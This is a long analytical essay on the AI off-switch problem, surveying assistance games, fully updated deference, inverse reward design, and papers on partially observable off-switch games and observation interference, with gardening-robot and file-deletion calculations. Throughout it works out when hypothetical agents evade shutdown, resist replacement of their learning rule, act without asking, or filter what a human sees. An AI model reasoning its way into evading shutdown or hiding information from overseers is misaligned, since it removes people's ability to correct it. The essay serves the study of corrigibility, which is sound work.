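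Suppose the gardening robot is 95% sure that its owner wants a lawn and sees a 5% chance that the owner wants roses. Sowing a lawn now has an expected value of 0.95. Knowing what the owner wants would raise this to 1, so the knowledge is worth 0.05. If finding out would take another month and the delay would reduce the value by 0.06, the robot starts sowing. It has finished learning with a 5% chance of being wrong, as Yudkowsky describes.

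But a robot that has stopped watching may still have a reason to defer. A month of watching costs 0.06, while leaving the switch connected may cost nothing. Suppose the owner makes mistakes at a rate e, both when she objects and when she doesn't, and that she does the garden herself, worth 0.6, if she switches the robot off. Leaving the switch connected while it sows the lawn is then worth

0.95 × (1 − e + 0.6e) + 0.05 × 0.6 × (1 − e) = 0.98 − 0.41e.

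This is more than 0.95 as long as e is below about 7%. If the robot were 99% sure that she wanted a lawn, e would have to be below about 1.5%.

Yudkowsky's answer leaves out that the robot can go on deferring after it has finished learning. Russell's requirement that the robot never be certain isn't enough, because a real owner makes mistakes and the robot needs enough doubt to outweigh them.

### How the agent reads a press

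In the example with three gardens, the robot treats a reach for the switch only as evidence against vegetables, so its estimate of c stays the same. This is an assumption about why people press switches, and a defender of assistance games can reject it.

Suppose the owner never makes mistakes and knows what the robot would do if it stayed on. She would reach for the switch only if having the robot off were better than everything it would go on to do, including the watching, the learning and the planting. If she reached for it, the robot could infer that 1 − c is less than 0.6, so it would shut down. Theorem 1 also implies that, with such an owner, the robot never prefers to evade a press.

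A press can also change the robot's estimate of c if the owner sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the robot is leaking oil into the soil, which she can see and it can't. Staying on costs 0.9 if it is leaking and 0.1 if it isn't. The average cost is 0.26, so the robot expects 0.74 from evading and only 0.6 from shutting down. What it does when she reaches for the switch depends on its human model:

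- If it thinks she reaches for the switch nine times in ten when there is a leak and one time in ten when there isn't, it becomes 69% sure of a leak. Its estimate of the cost rises to 0.65, so evading is worth 0.35 and it shuts down.
- If it thinks she reaches for the switch whenever she dislikes what it is planting, leak or no leak, its estimate doesn't change, and it evades.

The robot will stop only if it thinks she is at least 2.4 times as likely to reach for the switch when there is a leak as when there isn't. That ratio depends on the robot's model of her, and a plausible model can lead it to evade. For example, if she runs for the switch when the robot starts digging a vegetable patch, it could reasonably conclude that she is probably objecting to the vegetables rather than reacting to a leak.

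Designers could make shutdown commands easier to interpret. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* proposes giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the robot's proposal without telling it to shut down. If she can say "wait" whenever another action is worth trying, then "shut down" means that no other action is. In the game with 100 rounds, this leaves the robot no reason to stay on after she tells it to shut down. The result depends on the robot believing that she would have said "wait" if another action were worth trying. A person who shouts "shut down" in a panic may not have considered the robot's other options.

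Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives a more general argument for the defenders' side. When he tells his dog to drop something it has picked up on a walk, the dog drops it, although it would otherwise have preferred to eat it. The request changes what the dog prefers to do. He argues that an agent that would rather keep running may similarly prefer to stop once somebody asks it to, because the request is a credible signal that continuing could end very badly. He thinks critics could resist this argument by assuming that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state those preferences emphatically, but that critics still have to defend that assumption.

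The gardening robot in Yudkowsky's argument wants its owner to have the garden she wants, but it can treat her shouting only as evidence for or against possibilities it can represent. Thorstad's agent stops because it can represent the possibility that carrying on would be a catastrophe and takes an urgent request as a sign of one. Whether a real agent would do the same depends on what it has learned, and Thorstad's argument doesn't settle that. He does have a point about severity, though. He writes that his dog doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him. Similarly, an agent could learn people's values imperfectly without becoming willing to cause a catastrophe after they had warned it not to.

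The owner might also reach for the switch because she knows the robot is learning the wrong thing. Let r be the probability the robot gives to ending up with a worthless garden however long it watches her. Evading is then worth 1 − r − c, and the robot shuts down if r + c is more than 0.4. If r and c both start at 0.1, it evades. It would shut down instead if it thought she was about four times as likely to reach for the switch when its learning was faulty than when it was sound.

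But this doubt will lead the robot to shut down only if it believes that its learning is faulty, that its owner would do better without it, and that it can't repair the fault by taking her objection into account. If it merely suspects that there is a fourth sort of garden it hasn't considered, it can stay on and find out what that is, and evading is worth 1 − c again. People often believe all three things about a machine they want to switch off, but an ordinary Bayesian learner has no obvious way to believe them about itself, since it takes every objection into account and then trusts the result.

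A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes this as a missing level of correction, because an assistance game lets people correct the agent's beliefs about its objective but not how it forms them. The commenter would like an agent people could correct at every level, and suspects that Bayesian reasoning itself may be part of the problem.

### A perfect learner and its switch

Russell thinks that critics undervalue the step from writing down human values to writing down a method for learning them when they say it merely moves the problem up a level. He writes that working out the square root of a trillion-digit number in one's head is hopeless, but one can write down a method for finding square roots and prove that it is correct.

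Yudkowsky agrees that it is progress, and that a rule for learning all human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he thinks it is progress towards something else, which he calls a sovereign: an agent that acts on its own judgement of what is good for people. It can learn something about what people want from their commands, but it need not obey them. He writes in Alexander's post that if someone could state a perfect learning rule, the result would be a perfect sovereign, "but it still doesn't let you shut it down".

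If the rule were perfect, this might not matter much. If a gardening robot knew that its owner wanted roses and was about to plant them, it would leave her better off by 0.3, by her own standards, if it avoided an off switch she had reached for by mistake. However, the robot would not be shutdownable.

If the learning rule might be wrong, it matters that the agent has a reason to stop people from changing it. A forum post, *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, explains this by dividing the task into two parts. The easy part is learning facts about people, which even an agent with bad goals would want to do, if only to fool them. The hard part is writing the rule that picks out people's values from those facts. Suppose the gardening robot's rule is to infer what its owner wants from what she buys, and she has bought grass seed for a neighbour. The robot's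 designer wants to replace the rule with a better one. Under the current rule, the robot infers that she wants a lawn, and a robot with the new rule wouldn't give her one. The robot therefore has a reason to resist the replacement, just as the coffee robot has a reason to resist anything that would stop it from getting coffee.

Alexander doesn't side with either Russell or Yudkowsky. He thinks their disagreement comes down to whether an AI could end up with an uncorrectably wrong model of what people want. Yudkowsky's position makes sense if it could, and Russell's if it couldn't. They also disagree about how wrong an agent's prior would have to be to cause a disaster, and about whether anyone knows how to build such agents with modern methods. His summary explains well when the argument should worry people, but it doesn't settle whether the agent is shutdownable, since even an agent with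 a correct model may evade a press of the off switch that it takes for a mistake.

Yudkowsky's side has not changed its position since. The online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, restate the problem, and *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints the relevant parts. One failure they describe is an agent that predicts where its preference learning will end up and then ignores the "frantically waving humans" who say they made a mistake in the learning process. The resources add that MIRI held workshops on the underlying problem with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and that nobody came up with a really good idea. This is weak evidence that no solution exists, and the resources say that far less effort has gone into the problem than into string theory.

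A researcher who advised on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* accepts in a comment that it may be fine for an AI to stop deferring if it has learned someone's preferences perfectly. He sees a problem when the AI's model of those preferences is wrong. An AI that is convinced you love vanilla ice cream won't change its mind when you ask for chocolate, because it may attribute the request to a bias against admitting how plain your tastes are. But he doubts that strict corrigibility is attainable, or even desirable, since he wouldn't want an assistant that asked for approval before every minor action. He would prefer one that asks only when it is really uncertain, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated.

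The more likely an owner thinks it is that a robot has learned incorrectly, the more she should want one that always stops. With c at 0.1, the gardening robot gains her 0.3 by evading if it has learned correctly and loses her 0.7 if it hasn't. She would be better off with a robot that always stops if there is more than a 30% chance that it has learned incorrectly when she reaches for the switch. If the wrong garden were worth −10 to her rather than 0, a chance of about 3% would be enough.

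## How wrong the learned values must be before shutdown fails

Thresholds like these matter only if an agent can be badly wrong about what people want. Russell doubts that a sensibly designed agent would be. He thinks its designers would give it a prior that doesn't exclude the truth, and that a prior that excluded the truth but included something very close to it would do almost as well.

### A prior that rules nothing out

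In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Russell complains that his critics describe an agent that is "100% certain of a very bad U", where U is the utility function it has learned. He says this could happen only if its prior assigned zero probability to every possibility except that people want the universe tiled with paperclips in one of three colours. The gardening robot with three theories had a prior of this kind. It couldn't represent a meadow, so when its owner left the grass alone, it concluded that she wanted a lawn.

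Adding meadows to a prior is easy, but adding everything a person might care about is much harder. If a person's wants came down to 300 yes-or-no questions, there would be 2<sup>300</sup> possible sets of answers, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Carey pointed out that no agent can consider these one by one. In practice, an agent learns how much each feature on a limited list matters, and in effect assigns zero probability to the possibility that anything else does.

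Hadfield-Menell, who defends assistance games, grants much of this. On AXRP in 2021, he said that an advanced system would need to track kinds of uncertainty that the inference methods of the time could not handle, and that building a system as an assistance game would not by itself do much to reduce the risk of catastrophe. He thinks that finding the right prior partly means finding the right features. A social network may measure how much people use the site, for example, but not how much they regret using it. A longer list of features allows for more possibilities, so people have to tell the system more before it becomes useful, and working out what they want takes effort.

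Even a prior that includes the true values doesn't help much if the human model is wrong. The alarm-clock robot initially gave the truth a 50% probability and still became almost certain of the opposite, so Russell's "only" is too strong. A prior that also covered different human models would face the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

### Close in outcome and close in description

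Russell's fallback is that the prior may exclude the true utility function but include one that is 0.1% different, meaning that an agent maximising it would give people at least 99.9% of the utility they would get if the agent maximised the true one. He adds that this is probably far more than they would achieve unaided.

This defines closeness by outcome, so an agent that counts as close does little damage by definition. But designers work with descriptions, such as lists of features, weights and code, and they need to know whether a nearly correct description leads to a nearly correct outcome.

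Suppose a robot plants a 100-square-metre garden with x square metres of vegetables and y of flowers. The garden's true value to its owner is ln x + ln y, so each extra square metre of a crop adds less than the one before. The robot instead maximises ln x + w ln y, where w is the weight it gives to flowers, so it plants flowers on a share w / (1 + w) of the plot.

| Robot's weight on flowers | Vegetables | Flowers | Real value to the owner |
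| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (correct) | 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 0.999 | 50.025 | 49.975 | 7.82 |
| 0.001 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

Both wrong formulas contain the right crops and the right curve, but each has one wrong weight. The owner loses less than a millionth of a unit when that weight is 0.999, but nearly all her flowers when it is 0.001.

Percentages of utility can mislead, because adding the same amount to every outcome changes the percentages without changing anyone's preferences. Comparing the robot's results with what the owner could do alone is more informative. Suppose she can look after only half the plot by herself, and planting 25 square metres of each crop gives her a utility of 6.44. Compared with that, the robot with a weight of 0.999 leaves her 1.39 better off, and the one with a weight of 0.001 leaves her 4.14 worse off.

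The two robots are about equally hard to switch off. If each is sure of its own weight, and the owner would take over the garden if it stopped, the robot with the nearly correct weight expects to lose 1.39 by stopping and the other expects to lose 1.38. A near miss in Russell's sense therefore doesn't make an agent shutdownable, though it makes shutdown less necessary. Alexander chose his paperclip example to be outrageous, but he thinks the same considerations apply to an AI whose utility function is 0.1% off, so the method doesn't "fail gracefully".

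Designers could measure closeness by outcome only in the gardens where they tested the robot. If a fence had reserved half of the test plot for flowers, both robots would have planted identical gardens.

### The average of what remains

Yudkowsky replies to Russell that a fully updated agent will act on the average of the utility functions it still considers possible. He expects this average to be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. His argument doesn't require the prior to exclude any utility function.

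The garden example shows how valuable the robot's remaining uncertainty can be. Suppose the robot thinks the weight on flowers is either 1, which is correct, or 0.001. It plants according to the average weight.

| Probability it gives to the correct weight | Average weight | Flowers | Real value to the owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.001 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.011 | 1.1 | 4.68 |
| 10% | 0.101 | 9.2 | 6.72 |
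| 50% | 0.501 | 33.4 | 7.71 |

The owner is better off with the robot than alone once it gives the correct weight a probability of about 7%. This supports Russell, because a broad prior can prevent most of the damage even when learning has gone rather badly. But the broad prior helps here because the robot can compromise by planting a few flowers in case she wants them. If it had to choose between a lawn and a meadow for the whole plot, with equal stakes, a 10% chance that she wanted the meadow would not change its choice.

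Yudkowsky says the average will be far off for any learning rule anybody knows how to state. He doesn't prove this in the exchange. The garden example suggests that how far off the average is depends on how much weight the true values still have and on whether a compromise is possible.

### Leaving one thing off the list

A robot can't compromise over a feature missing from its list, because none of its theories gives that feature any weight. A list of 999 of the 1,000 things people care about is 99.9% complete, but it still has this problem. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens to the omitted feature.

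In this model, the state of the world has L attributes, and the human's utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The robot maximises a proxy for the human's utility. This proxy is fixed and depends on fewer than L attributes. Each attribute has a minimum value.

Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower one a little and use the freed resources to raise something in the proxy. Minimising the omitted attributes isn't always bad for the human. If the garden's owner valued a square metre of flowers exactly as much as one of vegetables, however many she had of each, a garden without flowers would suit her perfectly well.

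The second theorem gives the conditions under which the outcome is bad for the human. For every utility level u, consider the set of feasible states worth at least u to the human. Suppose all these sets are compact, which here means roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Then for any proxy of this kind and any u, however low, the human eventually ends up with no more than u if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the sets aren't all compact, some proxies aren't guaranteed to cause this harm. The sets are compact if utility and resource use are both sums over the attributes, each attribute has diminishing returns relative to the resources it uses, and no attribute ever reaches a point where increasing it takes almost no resources.

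The floor matters a great deal. Suppose the gardening robot ignores flowers completely:

- If a wall protects 10 square metres of flowers, the garden is worth ln 90 + ln 10 = 6.80, still more than the owner could manage alone.
- If the robot can dig up all but a thousandth of a square metre, the garden is worth −2.3, and the value keeps falling without limit as the floor approaches zero.

The damage can also take a while to appear. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a recommender system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100, and the proxy contains only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, the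 total rises to 20, when all four attributes stand at 5, then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The proxy rises the whole time, and at first the designers see only improvement, so they have no reason to shut the system down.

Unlike this robot, an agent in an assistance game keeps learning. But it can learn weights only for the features it has, so if one of the features is missing, any utility function it settles on will be a proxy of the kind in the theorem.

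Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the human can avoid this outcome by stepping in at regular intervals to replace the proxy or switch the robot off. In the worst case, the robot does enormous damage before the human can react, so the human can be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching it off at once and gaining nothing from it. If the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly, the human can keep giving it a new proxy made up of the attributes that currently matter most, and each step is an improvement until too many attributes matter equally. But in their model the off signal always works. They note that the robot must not hinder the human's ability to adjust the proxy, but a robot that maximises a fixed proxy has a reason to hinder it. A feature missing from the proxy therefore makes the off switch more important and gives the robot a reason to disable it.

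### Treating the stated goal as evidence

If designers can't write a complete goal, a robot could infer what they probably wanted from the reward function they chose and the environment they had in mind, as *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes.

Their example is a robot that travels to a target over dirt and grass. Its designer tests it on maps without lava, and the reward function she writes doesn't penalise lava because she never thought of it. The robot then meets some. If it takes the reward function literally, it may drive straight across. The proposed robot assumes instead that

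Pr(stated weights | true weights w) ∝ exp(β × w·φ).

Here φ counts how much of each terrain the robot would cross on the test maps if it followed the stated weights, so w·φ is the true value of that behaviour. The number β measures how skilled the designer is at choosing rewards. The test maps contain no lava, so the true weight on lava is multiplied by zero. The designer would have been just as likely to write the same reward function whether lava was very good or very bad, so seeing that function doesn't change the robot's belief about lava.

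Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose crossing takes 4 steps, going round takes 8, each step has a reward of −1, and lava is equally likely to be worth +20 or −20. On average, crossing is worth −4 and going round is worth −8, so a robot that maximises expected utility crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst reward function in a sample of plausible ones. Crossing is then worth −24, so the robot goes round. The robot can apply this test to each step or to the whole route, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists both among the options.

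In simulations on small grids, this robot avoided lava more often than one that took its reward function literally, even when it had no feature for lava and received only raw sensor readings. Both robots did worse when a classifier trained on the three familiar kinds of terrain first labelled each square. The classifier could mislead the literal robot by mistaking lava for the target. The other robot had a harder inference to make, because the behaviour it reasoned from depended on the classifier's labels rather than directly on the raw readings.

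The method would help with Carey's sign error. Suppose the designers meant to write 2 − 52θ for the value of clearing the attic but wrote 2 + 52θ, and tested the robot only in houses where the attic held nothing the owner treasured. The two formulas agree in those houses, because θ is 0, so the robot would consider both signs possible. If it started out thinking them equally likely, an order to shut down at the stairs would leave it about 99% sure that clearing the attic would do harm, and it would stop. It would also prefer the stairs to the ladder, since passing the button might save its owner from a large loss. If the designers had tested it in a house full of heirlooms, they would have noticed the error. But the method protects only against errors in the reward function that the robot treats as evidence, not against a wrong sign in the code that interprets this evidence.

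Planning for the worst also requires a standard of comparison, because rewards are relative. Hadfield-Menell explains on AXRP that his first attempt failed because it lacked one, and that designers have to specify what the robot should fall back on when it is unsure what to do. If the fallback is staying put, the robot acts only when acting is better than staying put under every reward function in its sample. Such a robot would be easy to stop but often useless. In the paper's comparison, the robot performed best when the standard was its average behaviour in training. That made its default to carry on much as it had in training, which is not the default a designer would choose for a robot that should stop when in doubt.

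The method has other limits. A robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Computing the robot's beliefs exactly requires solving a planning problem for every reward function the designer might have written, then summing over all of them, so even the small grids needed approximations. The method also can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward function. Its inventors expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to making it useful. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea, but still assumes that the stated reward is a weighted sum of features chosen in advance.

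### A request to stop as evidence of danger

Thorstad asks how wrong an agent would have to be to ignore people who were begging it to stop. He is responding partly to Elliott Thornley's theorem that an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what would happen with the button unpressed. Thorstad objects that this describes what the agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. Once someone asks, the agent has new evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic.

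One can write his argument as a calculation. Let g be what the agent expects to gain by carrying on if all goes well, K the harm if it ends in catastrophe, and o the odds of catastrophe before anyone objects. Let λ be how many times likelier people are to make an emphatic request if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. After such a request, the agent does better to stop if

λ × o × K > g.

Suppose g is 1, K is 10,000 and the odds are 1 to 100,000. Without a request, the expected harm is only about 0.1, so the agent carries on. With a request, it stops if λ is more than 10. If people switched their robots off every night, an ordinary press of the off switch would be almost worthless as evidence, but Thorstad allows for this by supposing that people can express how concerned they are.

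Thorstad says his critics must assume an agent that is "badly confused about, or largely unconcerned" with people's wishes. The calculation also shows which learning errors would produce such an agent.

| Error in what the agent has learned | Effect on the calculation | Does an emphatic request stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too little data | It is unsure of o and K | Usually, because the request is informative |
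| Weight of 0.999 on what the catastrophe would destroy | K hardly changes | Yes |
| Weight of 0.001 on it | K falls from 10,000 to 10 | Only if λ is above 10,000 |
| No feature for it | K is 0 | No |
| Wrong sign on it | The harm counts as a gain | No |
| A prior that excludes the catastrophe | o is 0 | No |
| A human model that explains requests away | λ is about 1 | No |

A missing feature or a wrong sign leaves an agent unconcerned, and the last two errors leave it badly confused. Thorstad is right that most learning errors are milder than this. A missing feature, for instance, would make an agent indifferent to a catastrophe only if the catastrophe left everything else the agent values intact. A catastrophe that killed everybody would ruin most of the things on a reasonably complete list of values.

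Critics can answer that the calculation treats a catastrophe as an unlikely accident. The AI in Alexander's story correctly predicts what it will do to people but is wrong about how much that matters, so warning it about the consequences would not correct its mistake. If its rule for learning values uses what people say only to infer their favourite colour, it will not count their screams as a reason to stop.

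Thorstad also argues that an agent that learns nothing from the request may still prefer to stop if it cares about respecting people's preferences. But an agent in an assistance game cares about this only if it has learned that people value being obeyed, so an error in its learned values could remove this reason to stop as well.

Thorstad also doubts that training leaves an agent's values arbitrary in new situations. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that performs perfectly in the training situations. In a new situation, any such function that favours shutting down has a counterpart that favours some state the agent can keep returning to. The more such states there are, the less likely the agent is to accept shutdown. Thorstad replies that someone who has learned not to steal will leave an unattended albino snake alone,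 even if they have never seen one and could do many other things with it. He thinks today's leading systems generalise similarly, though imperfectly.

*Inverse Reward Design* uses much the same assumption to make a robot cautious. The robot treats reward functions that fit the test maps equally well as equally good guesses. If Thorstad is right that training usually teaches more than this assumption implies, agents are less likely to have learned something terrible than Krakovna and Kramar's result suggests, and a robot built on *Inverse Reward Design* may be more cautious than it needs to be.

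Thorstad limits his claim to cases where carrying on would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. By the same calculation, protection is much weaker when the stakes are smaller. If K were 50 rather than 10,000 and nothing else changed, λ would have to be above 2,000. The owner of the attic, who stands to lose 50, could shout at a robot that had learned her values only slightly wrong and still fail to stop it.

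## Human mistakes, unequal information and agents that do not value learning

An agent can refuse to defer even if its prior over what people want is correct and its reward function has no bugs. Whether it leaves its off switch alone also depends on how reliable people are, how much they know, and how the agent treats new information.

### Wrong refusals and wrong approvals

The magazine example assumed that the owner makes mistakes at the same rate whether the right answer is yes or no. Real people may lean one way. A busy owner might approve everything, while an anxious one might refuse too often. Wängberg and colleagues let the two error rates differ, and describe the robot's choice with five numbers:

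- p, the probability that the action is beneficial
- G, its average benefit if it is beneficial
- L, its average harm if it is harmful
- n, the rate at which the human wrongly says no
- y, the rate at which she wrongly says yes

Acting at once is worth pG − (1 − p)L, and deferring is worth p(1 − n)G − (1 − p)yL. The robot therefore prefers to act if

p × n × G > (1 − p) × (1 − y) × L.

The left-hand side is what it expects to lose through wrong refusals, and the right-hand side is the harm that correct refusals would prevent.

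Suppose again that the robot is 90% sure that the magazines are clutter. Acting gains 10 if they are and loses 10 if they aren't, so it is worth 8 on average. If the owner approves every good plan but also half of the harmful ones, deferring is worth 8.5, so the robot asks her. If she instead refuses every harmful plan but also 12% of the good ones, deferring is worth 7.92, so the robot acts without asking, even though she is now better at catching harmful plans.

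Wängberg and colleagues present their result as covering any belief and any kind of irrationality, but the five numbers are enough only if the human's mistakes don't depend on how much is at stake. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, and the human wrongly refuses it only when it is worth 1. She makes a mistake half the time and the average benefit is 10, so the formula gives deferring a value of 5. The correct value is 9.5, because she approves the action whenever it is worth 19. The formula therefore gives too low a value for deferring to people who take more care when more is at stake.

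### Why uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient

Wängberg and colleagues treat a person who makes a mistake as trying to minimise her own utility. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) call this counterintuitive and object that the robot in that model never learns what the human prefers.

In this version, the human first sends the robot a list of her preferences, such as preferring a risotto with 6.5 units of butter to one with 3.5. From these, the robot estimates how much she would like any amount of butter, with a margin of error. It can then cook a new recipe, ask her first, or stick with the best recipe she already knows. If it asks, she compares the new recipe with the known one, with some random error, so she is most likely to choose wrongly when the two are almost equally good.

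| | She never makes mistakes | She sometimes makes mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Robot is certain of her tastes** | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is never best |
| **Robot is uncertain** | Deferring is always best | Deferring is best if the robot is uncertain enough, given her error rate |

A robot that defers to a fallible human must therefore be uncertain, but an uncertain robot may still not defer.

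Benavoli and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulations, with the robot learning from 30 noisy choices in each. They compared four ways for the robot to form its beliefs. One kept only a best estimate of the human's tastes, which they compare to using an ordinary neural network, and a robot using it never deferred. The other three also kept a margin of error, and robots using them sometimes deferred. One of these three had the same best estimate as the robot that never deferred, so only the margin of error can explain why it sometimes deferred. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid models that give no measure of uncertainty.

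They interpret any failure to defer as disabling the off switch. This is broader than the everyday meaning, since a robot that cooks a new risotto without asking might still stop if told to.

### The price of asking

Questions also take up people's time. In the signalling game, if each message reduces the human's payoff, a robot that is certain of her tastes never defers, even if she never makes mistakes. An uncertain robot defers only if it expects the benefit to outweigh the loss from one more message.

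These losses add up over a long task. Suppose a robot cleans a kitchen in 100 small steps. It thinks each step has a 99% chance of being worth 1 to its owner and a 1% chance of being worth −10, perhaps because it would throw out her sourdough starter. Asking an owner who never makes mistakes would save an average of 0.1 per step. If having to answer is worth −0.2 to her each time, the robot doesn't ask.

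The robot could ask her once about the whole plan, but this would be pointless. The plan does more harm than good only if at least ten of its hundred steps go wrong, and the chance of that is less than one in ten million. If she refused, the robot would conclude that she had made a mistake. So it starts cleaning without asking, even though it expects about one step to do harm.

A long plan is also harder for people to judge than a single step, so the robot has to allow for more mistakes in their answers. Designers could have the owner approve only plans that stop for permission at every step. She could easily check that a plan did this, but the number of questions would grow with the length of the task, and a robot that asked before rinsing each plate would be safe but of little use.

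Failing to ask the owner is less serious than resisting shutdown, because the cleaning robot may still stop as soon as its owner tells it to. In a longer game, however, it may also have a reason to ignore that order, as did the robot with 99 rounds left that stayed on to ask about a second action.

### When the agent knows something the human doesn't

So far, the assistant's reason for not deferring to the human has been that she makes mistakes. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that an assistant may bypass a human who never makes a mistake, if each of them knows something the other doesn't. In their game, the human and the assistant each see part of the situation, and the assistant then acts, waits for her decision, or switches itself off. The game has one round, and there is no penalty for answering. Garber and colleagues look for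 the pair of strategies that gives the highest average payoff.

In one example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code to delete the files, written for one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

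| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Computer runs 1.0** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **Computer runs 2.0** | −1 (nothing gets deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average payoff is then 1. They can do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code. The human then knows that a request means new code, so she agrees only on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. No other pair of strategies does as well, so the best assistant runs old code without permission, even though that code fails half the time.

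If the assistant could tell her what kind of code it had, it could always leave the decision to her, and the average payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove a general version of this. They show that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything relevant that it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. The original off-switch game fits the first case, because the robot has no private information and the human knows her own preferences.

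The assistant can defer less as the human learns more. In a second example, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the code is type A or B, again with all combinations equally likely.

| | Type A | Type B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **1.0** | +1 | −5 |
| **1.1** | −2 | +3 |
| **2.0** | +3 | +3 |

If she can see only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2, the assistant does best to wait every time. She agrees only when the version is 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If she can see the full version number, the assistant does best to run type A without asking and wait only with type B. This gives an average payoff of 4/3, compared with 7/6 for waiting every time.

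Her extra knowledge makes a hint from the assistant more useful. If the assistant asks only about type B code, she knows from being asked that the code will crash version 1.0 but work on version 1.1. The hint wasn't worth giving when she couldn't tell those versions apart. But the assistant can give this hint only by not asking about type A code.

Garber and colleagues also show that an assistant may defer less if it knows less. More communication can have the same effect. In some games, adding one message to those the assistant can send makes it go from always waiting to almost never waiting. Reducing the number of messages the human can send can also make the assistant wait less. If the assistant can tell the human everything it has seen, always waiting is again one of the best strategies.

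If the human and the assistant both choose their strategies optimally, more information and communication never lower their average payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that it still matters when the assistant bypasses the human for her own benefit, because the payoffs may leave out some of what she cares about. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

The better strategies in these examples seem to need a human who reads a request for permission as a hint, which is a lot to expect of most computer users. But Garber and colleagues find that even when the human ignores such hints, giving her more information can make the assistant wait less, and can also lower the average payoff.

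### When the agent chooses what the human sees

People decide whether to press a machine's off switch partly by watching what it does. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an assistant that fully shares a person's goals would ever interfere with what she sees. The paper defines interference as choosing an action that leaves her with less information than another action with otherwise identical effects.

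An assistant with no private information never needs to hide information from the human if she chooses her strategy optimally. In one example, the assistant installs software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation fails half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, which is worth 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log will show when its installation has failed.

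Emmons and colleagues find three situations in which a helpful assistant does interfere.

In the first, a human asks for a list of the available versions of a program. The assistant knows which of them would work with her other software but can't tell her, so the best it can do is remove the others from the list. If it could communicate freely with her, it would no longer need to remove them.

In the second, the assistant has an incentive to learn her preferences. She is choosing between two computers that differ only in processor brand, which matters little to her. The assistant makes one of them look as if it has a powerful graphics chip, so that her choice reveals which kind of machine she prefers. It will later have to choose between the two kinds for her. The incentive to mislead her disappears if she can tell the assistant her preferences.

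In the third, more detail would lead her to make more mistakes. She has to choose between two settings for a command. One is worthless, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. She could learn which setting is better and by how much from a full manual, but only which is better from a short summary. She is noisily rational. At the example's error level, with the manual she picks the wrong setting 27% of the time when the better one is worth 1, and almost never when it is worth 7. With the summary, she treats the better setting as worth 4 and picks the wrong one about 2% of the time. She gets 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, so the assistant hides the manual.

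None of these games has an off switch, but they matter for the defence of assistance games, which relies on people objecting when something is wrong. Someone who sees only a filtered list may not know there is anything to object to. Emmons and colleagues point out that if she knows the assistant's strategy, she can allow for the filtering and still form accurate beliefs, which is why they call it interference rather than deception. An owner who doesn't know the strategy may assume the list is complete. This may do her no harm if the assistant is right about what she wants, but if it is wrong, it may remove the one item that would have led her to switch it off.

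### Agents that would rather not hear the answer

Neth first objects that an agent may not meet the conditions of I. J. Good's theorem and may therefore turn down free information. He describes three kinds of agent that might do this, and the magazines can illustrate each.

The first is an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a rule for such agents called risk-weighted expected utility. The agent starts with the utility of the worst possible outcome and adds each successive gain in utility, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. For a cautious agent, this function might be the square of the probability.

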